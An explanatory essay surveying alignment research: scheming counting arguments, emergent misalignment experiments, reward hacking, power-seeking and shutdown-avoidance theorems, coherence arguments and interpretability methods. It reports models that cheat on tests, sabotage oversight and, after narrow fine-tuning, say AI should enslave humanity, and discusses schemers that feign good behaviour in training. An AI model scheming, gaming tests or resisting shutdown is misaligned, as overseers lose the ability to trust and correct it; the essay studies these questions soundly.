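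The theory accounts for this if memorising is more accurate but also more complex than regression, because the learner should then start with the simpler method and switch later. Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating λ for the finished networks, measuring how much the error rose at nearby settings of the weights. The memorising networks became more complex as the number of rules grew, and they overtook regression at about the number of rules where networks began to use regression temporarily. This experiment reverses the story about shortcuts and human values, because simplicity favoured the solution that generalised and further training replaced it with memorising.

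Some of the test's results did not match the theory. A Bayesian learner should always abandon regression eventually, since memorising is more accurate for any finite set of rules, but the networks trained on 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small, been trained too briefly or lost their ability to change, or that ordinary training may differ from Bayesian learning in some unidentified way. Their estimates of λ also stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, which they did not expect from the theory.

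Ordinary training follows a single path through the space of weights, and no known formula converts the number of examples a Bayesian learner has seen into a number of training steps. The figure of 671,000 therefore applies only to the idealised learner and does not predict when a real training run would switch solutions. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance between the two, in a task where they could write down both solutions beforehand. No one can list the solutions that training a language model might find.

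### Counting possible schemers

The dispute about scheming depends on the same trade-off. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an argument based on counting goals. If a model plans ahead, knows it is in training and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, behaving well for now is a sensible means to that end. The same is true for a huge range of other long-term goals, while few goals would make a model behave well for the sake of behaving well. So if training instils one of the goals that lead to good behaviour, it will probably be a schemer's.

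Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. There are 10^10,000 ways to sort 10,000 new photographs into ten classes, all compatible with a perfect score on the training images, and nearly all of them get only about 10% of the labels right. Treating these outcomes as equally likely would therefore predict about 10% accuracy, but the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels got about 86% right. Belrose and Pope see no reason to trust the same method to predict goals.

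Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training searches through settings of the weights rather than lists of outputs. Of the settings that fit the training data, more generalise than don't, which matches what happens in practice. The argument for expecting scheming then survives if more settings produce schemers than honest models.

Nobody knows whether training favours the schemer or the honest model, but singular learning theory gives an idea of how much the answer matters. By assumption, the two models do equally well in training, so the difference in their losses, ΔL, is zero and only the complexity term, Δλ ln n, separates them. If their λs differ by just 1, a Bayesian learner with a million examples favours the model with the lower λ by about a million to one, whichever model that is.

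One can argue for either. A schemer could store a short goal and work out from it how to behave, while an honest model has to learn everything people care about. But the schemer also has to know what people care about to imitate it, and has to work out when to pretend. These are guesses about how a network would encode goals, and no one has measured λ for a scheming model and an honest one with equal training scores. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues treats the inductive biases of pretraining and safety fine-tuning as important for judging how likely deception is. The counting argument gives a reason to investigate scheming but doesn't establish how likely it is. Belrose and Pope's objection removes one argument for expecting scheming, without showing that scheming is rare.

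### Insecure code and general malice

Fine-tuning changes a network that pretraining has already filled with patterns from human writing, and some changes to such a network are much easier than others. Jan Betley and colleagues came across an example in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The data didn't mention ethics or politics. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects.

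The effect, which the researchers named emergent misalignment, also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study, which *Nature* published in January 2026. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, Nature Asia reports, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the data presented as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent reason for writing it also mattered.

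Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a website's summary of later research, reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow harmful training would produce broader misalignment. This second-hand account gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how far off the experts were.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Bad advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar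 effect on OpenAI's o3-mini. Since a reward carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something already present in the model.

Their candidate is a persona, a character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. Pretraining text contains villains, cynics and comedians as well as helpful experts. If a model starts to write more like a character who gives bad advice, the bad advice in the fine-tuning data becomes more probable and the training error falls. But the model picks up that character's other traits too.

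To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 that looked most promising, and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became malicious. Ten features had strong control over misalignment. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Personas, including a "bad boy persona", also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models that were rewarded for wrong answers.

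Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features resemble, but finding out whether the stories are the cause would require pretraining a model without them.

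*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice had equally strong effects on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. In their reinforcement learning experiments, however, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it, so safety training seems to give some protection there.

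*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind this kind of research, reports results that are harder to account for with the persona explanation. Its experiments used training data that expressed unusual tastes but had no malicious content. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 4.52% were. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. It is not obvious what malicious persona a model would infer from someone's taste in art, so some misalignment may come from the disturbance caused by fine-tuning itself, whatever the data contain.

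Rates of misaligned answers vary widely between studies and can't be compared directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. It used 168 questions, while the *Position* experiments used eight questions and different models. Researchers also set different thresholds for what counts as misaligned.

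Still, the persona research has produced something close to a forecast. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model scored zero on the misalignment test. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could use the feature as an early warning. But Wang and colleagues found it by searching for the cause of a behaviour they already knew about, and they describe this as a relatively easy case. It is uncertain whether the method would reveal a problem no one had thought of.

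Good behaviour spreads as well. After a model was trained on insecure code, retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misaligned answers, and retraining it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5%. These results are evidence that values are easy to restore, although the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

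Intelligibberish also reports a finding that would connect these experiments to the theory of simplicity. In the research it summarises, a model that had become harmful in general had a lower training error than one that was harmful only in the narrow task, and it was less sensitive to small disturbances. If that holds, the generally harmful model is both more accurate on the training data and simpler, and the formula from singular learning theory would favour it at any number of examples. The finding also suggests that the counting argument is weakest for language models where it assumes that training draws goals from everything an agent might want. Training starts among characters that people have written about, so researchers would need to know how close a schemer is to those characters.

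### Cheating, and the wording of prompts

Developers rarely set out to train a model on insecure code, but they often reward cheating by accident. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the supplied tests and does nothing else. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It deceived people more, made up more facts and was more inclined to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active. Yet it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, so that test alone would not have revealed these changes.

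In a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products, the wording of the training prompts changed what generalised. Several groups now use this effect in a technique called inoculation prompting. The developer explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training, and the model then behaves better when no one asks for it. According to the persona explanation, this happens because a model that cheats against its instructions is acting like a dishonest character, while one that cheats on request is following instructions. Betley and colleagues' result with educational code fits this explanation.

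If this is right, knowing which actions training rewards is not enough to predict a model's values, because the same action can teach different things depending on the request before it. The technique may also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave a model that passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a conversation resembles its bad training data.

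### Alignment as a learning problem

Even without a way to predict what a model will learn, a developer can check the result systematically. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for this called Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard form of guarantee in learning theory. Classical PAC bounds concern new examples of a single task with a single measure of error. Aligned-PAC adds a second level, which concerns whether a model that meets the requirements used in its training will also meet requirements it has never encountered.

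Each requirement has three parts: a measure of failure ℓ, a source of situations D, and a highest acceptable level of failure τ. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how often it hits obstacles in dangerous situations, and another how far it strays from normal human driving on quiet roads. Let T be a probability distribution over all the requirements that matter. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

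Pr[average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ], for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

This is the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement. Once the model meets a requirement, exceeding it does not lower this probability further, so a car cannot make up for collisions by driving more naturally on quiet roads. An ordinary average would allow that, particularly because dangerous situations are rare.

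The most practical guarantee applies to a finished model. A tester draws N requirements at random from T, tests the model on k fresh situations for each, and accepts it only if it passes the test for every requirement. Suppose the model violates more than a share ε of all requirements by a margin greater than γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test for one of these requirements misses the violation with probability at most e^(−2kγ²), which is at most one half if k is at least ln 2 / (2γ²). Each requirement drawn then has at least an ε/2 chance of exposing the model. The chance that the model passes all N tests is therefore at most e^(−Nε/2), which equals δ when N is 2 ln(1/δ) / ε.

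The formula gives a total of 21,000 tests (600 requirements with 35 situations each) for 95% confidence that the model violates no more than 1% of requirements by over ten percentage points. Running that many tests is quite feasible, and the number doesn't depend on the size of the network. But ten percentage points is a wide margin if the requirement is that a model should almost never lie. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point raises the total to about 208 million tests.

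Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method. It trains a model, tests it on all the training requirements, gives more weight to the ones it did badly on, and trains another model with the new weights. After many rounds, the finished system picks one of these models at random each time someone uses it. They prove that the system will meet every training requirement on average over these random picks if some model could meet them all with room to spare and training finds a good enough model in every round. They assume the second condition without proving it. A particular model in the mix may do much worse than the average.

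All these guarantees depend on T. The agent that ignores coins would pass any number of CoinRun requirements that always put the coin on the right. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a distribution that captures what people want, and note that a long list of near-duplicates would add little. They suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. The guarantees also require the developer to finalise the model before drawing the test requirements. If the model fails and the developer adjusts it in response, the next check needs new requirements.

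The largest open question is how many requirements a model must meet in training before it will meet the rest. The answer above for a finished model does not depend on how the model learned, but a forecast made before training would need to account for the network, the training method and how the requirements resemble one another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can give simple bounds when the number of possible models is finite, but for large networks their bounds are loose, as in ordinary learning theory.

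## Do theorems about ideal rational agents apply to trained models?

Researchers can rarely predict which goals training will instil. An older approach, meant to work without that knowledge, is to define rational choice and work out how any agent that meets the definition would behave, however it was made. The best-known universal claims about AI risk come from this approach, which predates large language models.

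### Utility, planning and AIXI

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists their four axioms in his essay *There are no coherence theorems*:

- Completeness: between any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
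- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the highest value of

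Σ p(x) × u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of x. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser. To find the numbers, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7. The axioms demand only consistency, so an agent that values nothing but paperclips can satisfy them as well as one that values human welfare.

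To act over many steps, an agent also has to plan. In planning research, a world model gives the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A planner values each final state by its utility and works backwards:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × V(s′)

The value of a state is therefore the average value of what comes next if the agent takes the best action. With ten actions and 20 steps there are 10^20 sequences to compare, so practical planners such as chess programs look only some way ahead and estimate the value of what follows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now also use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

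Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines planning with learning, for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that would produce exactly the observations o and rewards r from step 1 to step m if AIXI took the actions a, so it is one complete hypothesis about the world. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and shorter programs get more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. The square brackets contain the total reward from now through step m. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations and rewards at each step, assuming that AIXI always responds with its best action. The "arg max" picks the action that starts the best plan. After the next observation, AIXI discards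 every program that predicted something else and calculates again.

No computer can carry this out, because the last sum covers all programs. Some of them run forever without producing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which programs never finish. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. It needs about t × 2^l steps to choose each action, and 2^l is about 10^301 when l is only 1,000.

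### From utility to power

Beliefs and values are separate in these formulas. One could keep AIXI's method of prediction, replace the reward in the brackets with a count of paperclips, and get an equally intelligent agent with a different aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it roughly as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, so a system that reasons well about means will not necessarily care about human welfare.

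This is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible. But whoever writes the formula chooses to make the separation. In a language model, the same training data shape both what the model can do and what it tends to do, and the two may be correlated in practice even if they don't have to be.

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*) then asked what agents with different goals would have in common. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives, keeps its present goals, and gains resources and information. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things as means to their goals. Later writers grouped most of these means under the term "power".

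*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges Bostrom's step from the claim that power raises the chance of achieving a goal to the conclusion that agents will pursue power. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. Robbing a bank would bring most people closer to something they want, but few people do it. The paper argues that anyone who claims AI will lead to catastrophe must show that AI agents would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

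A defender can correctly answer that a utility function already includes everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no further goals to restrain it. But then nobody can tell whether power is worth what an agent would give up for it without knowing what else the agent values, and the orthogonality thesis leaves that open.

### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the argument into theorems. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose an agent can "commit", which leads to one outcome, or "wait", which lets it choose later among three others. The values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Waiting gives access to three of them, so it is the better action with probability 3/4. If waiting left 999 outcomes open, the probability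 would be 99.9%.

The theorems themselves don't require independent draws. They apply to any reward function and cover every way of reassigning its rewards to the states of the world. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged in 24 ways, and the committed outcome gets the highest reward in 6 of them. Turner and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the environment, that if the choices available after action A include a copy of those available after action B, at least as many arrangements favour A as favour B. This is what "most" goals means in their results.

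"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state has a power of 1/2 if the agent can reach one final state from it, 2/3 if it can reach two, and 3/4 if it can reach three.

Shutdown counts as one final state that the agent cannot leave. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads straight to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most arrangements of rewards therefore make it best to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring. By the same theorem, a robot that maximises average reward will tend not to spend the rest of its life idling in any particular spot on the floor. It can still pass through that spot, but it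 has to avoid shutdown altogether because it could not leave. The theorem is therefore not evidence of a will to live, and it would apply equally to any other single state from which there is no return.

More power isn't always better, even in this setting. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which the action that leads to more power is best with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. Counting options can also mislead when the agent cannot find them. They point out that you could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the results from optimal agents to nearly optimal ones, which brings them closer to describing trained systems.

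### Where the goals come from

The larger gap is that the 3/4 figure depends on every outcome being equally likely to get the highest value, whereas developers train models to make some outcomes more attractive than others. Suppose committing means stopping when asked, and training instils a goal that ranks this outcome first with probability q and a random goal otherwise. The probability that waiting is best is then (1 − q) × 3/4, which is 75% if q is zero but 7.5% if q is 0.9. With q at 0.9, it stays just under 10% even if waiting keeps 999 outcomes open. The theorem doesn't give q, which can only be estimated with knowledge of training. The argument that counts possible schemers has the same weakness.

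Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others. They also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They still think it may be hard to find rewards that create no harmful incentives. They may be right, but that is a claim about designers and training, so it needs evidence beyond the theorems.

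Philosophers have since tested how much of the thesis holds in a more general setting. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also considers agents whose goals are unknown. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some means as convergent but does not count power among them. According to Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's AI Frontiers article *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Gallow finds "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks people vastly overstate it when they call catastrophe the default.

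Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He models an expected-utility maximiser in a finite tree of choices and chance events, and represents ignorance about its goals by a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike. He finds that power is a convergent means in this model, but also proves that one cannot rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For instance, whether money or information gives an agent more power may depend on what it wants to do. The thesis predicts more when absolute power is within reach, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as any other agent, whatever its goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore least informative about today's limited systems and more informative about hypothetical systems far stronger than their surroundings. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the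 wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it isn't clear that training out unwanted tendencies will be hard.

### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and much of the older literature uses the coherence argument to support expecting this of any advanced agent. According to this argument, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. The conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent must maximise expected utility, because it would not choose such a strategy.

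Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't mention losses. Dutch book theorems show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these theorems restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses and overlooked completeness.

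An agent can have incomplete preferences without being confused. Someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single utility scale can represent their preferences.

Defenders of completeness reply with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with incomplete preferences poorer. The owner of the egg and a dollar swaps both for the album, since they don't prefer what they have. Then they swap the album for the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album either, and have lost a dollar. But neither trade was forced on them, and they could avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule allows the swap for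 the album but not the swap back. Thornley shows that it protects an agent from every money pump used to defend completeness. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. The best money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

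Some readers have answered that every theorem has premises and that Thornley uses the term "coherence theorem" too narrowly. This reply doesn't show that training will give models complete preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version of the original argument, in which an agent that keeps losing things it cares about has a reason to change, and this pushes agents towards pursuing goals more consistently. The strength of the push depends on how often incoherence leads to such losses. Training does not expose models to all possible money pumps, so a model could keep a gap in its preferences that never lowers its reward.

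Grace was responding to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Even a rock maximises a utility function that rewards lying still. We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that an advanced agent maximises expected utility until we specify what its utility can depend on. If utility can depend only on final outcomes, the claim has content, but it also rules out an agent that refuses to lie even when lying would serve its goals, and many very capable people have preferences like that.

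*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the strongest opposing position. It argues that general intelligence means being able to find a path to an outcome in any environment, so every step of general reasoning needs an objective, and nobody can build general intelligence without goal-directedness. On this view, if today's models do not behave like goal-directed agents, that only shows that they are not yet generally intelligent.

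This would explain why evidence from current models has persuaded so few pessimists. But the essay concedes that it is very hard to tell from outside whether a system below superhuman level has general intelligence, so the claim is hard to test before the moment the essay warns about. The essay also accepts that a general intelligence need not have a fixed goal and can take on whatever objective it is given. The argument for resistance to shutdown, however, requires a system that holds on to an objective of its own and protects it from change.

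### Reward and imitation

AIXI maximises reward by construction, and it is tempting to assume that reinforcement learning produces an agent with the same aim. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, argued against this in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. His point is easiest to see in the simplest rule for updating a network after it takes action a in state s:

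new weights = old weights + η × R × ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest, R is the reward and η sets the step size. AIXI compares rewards when it chooses an action, whereas in this rule the training program multiplies the weight change by the reward after the network has acted. The network need not represent the reward at all. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin behaved as one would expect from Turner's account.

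A model that knows it is in training could still come to aim at reward, even though the essay refutes the inference that training with reward must produce that aim. Aiming at reward would score well in every training task, so the update rule would also strengthen that aim. Models that cheat on programming tests might be aiming at reward or might have learned a habit of satisfying tests, and their scores would be the same either way.

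Goldstein and Salib make a related point in their AI Frontiers essay. Language models learn first by imitating human text, so their goals, like their ways of reasoning, should roughly resemble those of the people they imitate. The classic argument for catastrophe, as Goldstein and Salib present it, instead models an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. Language models also don't appear to be maximisers. In one version of Bostrom's paperclip story, an AI that has made exactly a million paperclips turns the solar system into machinery for checking its count. Goldstein and Salib find it hard to imagine a language model doing this.

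Goldstein and Salib themselves stress that resembling people does not make an AI system safe. People compete for scarce resources, sometimes violently, and human-like AI systems might compete with us. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that the characters a model learns from text include villains. Imitation therefore makes a model's goals less like a random draw from all possible goals and closer to a draw from human characters. This changes the odds that the model is safe, but it doesn't establish what those odds are.

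Goldstein and Salib also expect reinforcement learning to weaken their argument. Reasoning models start as imitators, but reinforcement learning then rewards any chain of reasoning that ends in a correct answer. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, learned in a similar way and plays moves that strike people as alien. Goldstein and Salib wrote in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1 were new, so the strength of their original argument now depends on how far later training has moved models away from imitation. The evidence so far is mixed, since the personas that appeared in Wang and colleagues' o3-mini experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can select among imitated characters as well as replace them.

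Training on long tasks might make models more like the agents in the older picture. If each of five steps can go wrong in ten ways, there are 100,000 combinations of obstacles, and a model cannot have practised a response to each. It will do better if it keeps track of the intended outcome and chooses its actions accordingly. Developers want this, because people who delegate a task usually know the result they want better than how to get it. But this training rewards pursuing the goal the user has set, so it gives a reason to expect persistence and resourcefulness within a task. Researchers have to measure whether a model also develops aims that outlast the task, or pursues them more consistently as it becomes more capable.

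### What competence requires

One recent theorem avoids most of these disputes because its assumptions are about an agent's abilities rather than the consistency of its preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve enough different multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

Their conditions are precise. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, the probabilities P(s′|s, a) never change, and the agent sees the full state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent receives the goal as an input. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem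 then says that one can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose that pressing a button switches on a lamp 30% of the time. The agent must choose whether to aim for the lamp to come on at most r times in 100 presses or more than r times, and its first action shows which goal it has picked. If r is 10, a competent agent picks "more than 10", and if r is 60, it picks "at most 60". An optimal agent switches between r = 29 and r = 30, which reveals that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent's switching point gives a less exact estimate, and the bound allows for that.

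If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the bound is about 0.075 for n = 101 and about 0.0075 for n = 10,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can be highly competent by this standard and still be badly wrong about rare events, some of which may matter most for safety.

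The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. These agents only need to know which action is most likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from their choices. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

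Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half for the random agents. An agent therefore cannot avoid having to learn about its environment by randomising its actions. The proof also requires competence at far fewer goals.

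This result needs none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which Richens and colleagues say current systems do not satisfy. But it is conditional, and nobody has shown that a language model meets the condition in an open-ended world where the probabilities shift and the number of states has no practical limit. It also proves less than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues state that the world model is present in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, but that the theorem does not show the agent using it to plan. Finding out whether trained networks plan requires experiments on their internal activity. Because each goal comes from outside the agent, the theorem also has no implications for what an agent would want if left to itself. It could be used to argue that overseers will be able to extract what a capable agent knows, but also that such an agent will know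 enough to get around them.

### Descriptions and conditional results

The classic picture is out of date as a description of today's language models. Developers do not write utility functions into them, training does not draw their goals at random from all conceivable goals, and a model does not automatically seek the reward used to train it. Defenders sometimes reply that the theorems describe a limit that systems approach as they improve. This is a fair reading of Richens and colleagues' theorem, because its bound tightens steadily as competence grows and applies well short of perfection. The coherence argument has no comparable result. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid every sure loss while its preferences stay incomplete, so avoiding losses does not by itself push it towards maximising expected utility.

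The theorems still apply wherever their premises hold. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect an agent to seek power if it ranks long-term outcomes on a single scale, nothing in its training favours giving up control, and it has a realistic chance of gaining far more control. Orthogonality is also still a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will have good aims.

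## How much of a large language model can researchers explain?

Theorems about agents don't establish what a trained network computes to reach an answer, so researchers have to examine the network directly. They can now trace parts of some computations in large language models well enough to change an answer in a way they predicted, but nobody can fully explain how such a model produces even a one-word answer. Partial explanations still help in assessing claims about how a model will generalise, because they can show which mechanism it has learned.

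### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and a last step converts the final version into a score for every token the model could produce next. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. They call the values inside the network on a given input its activations. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. The other layers, multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, process the information at each position with many simple units called neurons.

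Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread across many neurons, which researchers call a feature. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions can overlap slightly, and the overlap does little harm when only a few concepts are active at once.

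A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told which concepts to expect. It takes an activation vector x, computes a longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "toxic persona". Neither term measures whether the model uses these features, so researchers need to test that separately.

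### Probes and activation patching

A researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe instead. To detect harmful requests, for example, one collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the others. This is cheap and often very accurate. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but the information may not be what the researcher had in mind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, found that their harmful and harmless prompts also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a probe could pick up on that. Even a probe that detects the right thing doesn't show that the model uses the information.

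Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say one about Dallas and one about Oakland, and saves the activations from the second run. The researcher then repeats the first run with the activations at one layer and position replaced by the saved ones. If the answer switches from the capital of Texas to the capital of California, something in the replaced activations affects the answer. A whole activation vector carries many features, so the switch does not show which of them mattered. If the answer doesn't switch, the information there may still matter, because the model may reach the same answer by another route.

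### From Dallas to Austin

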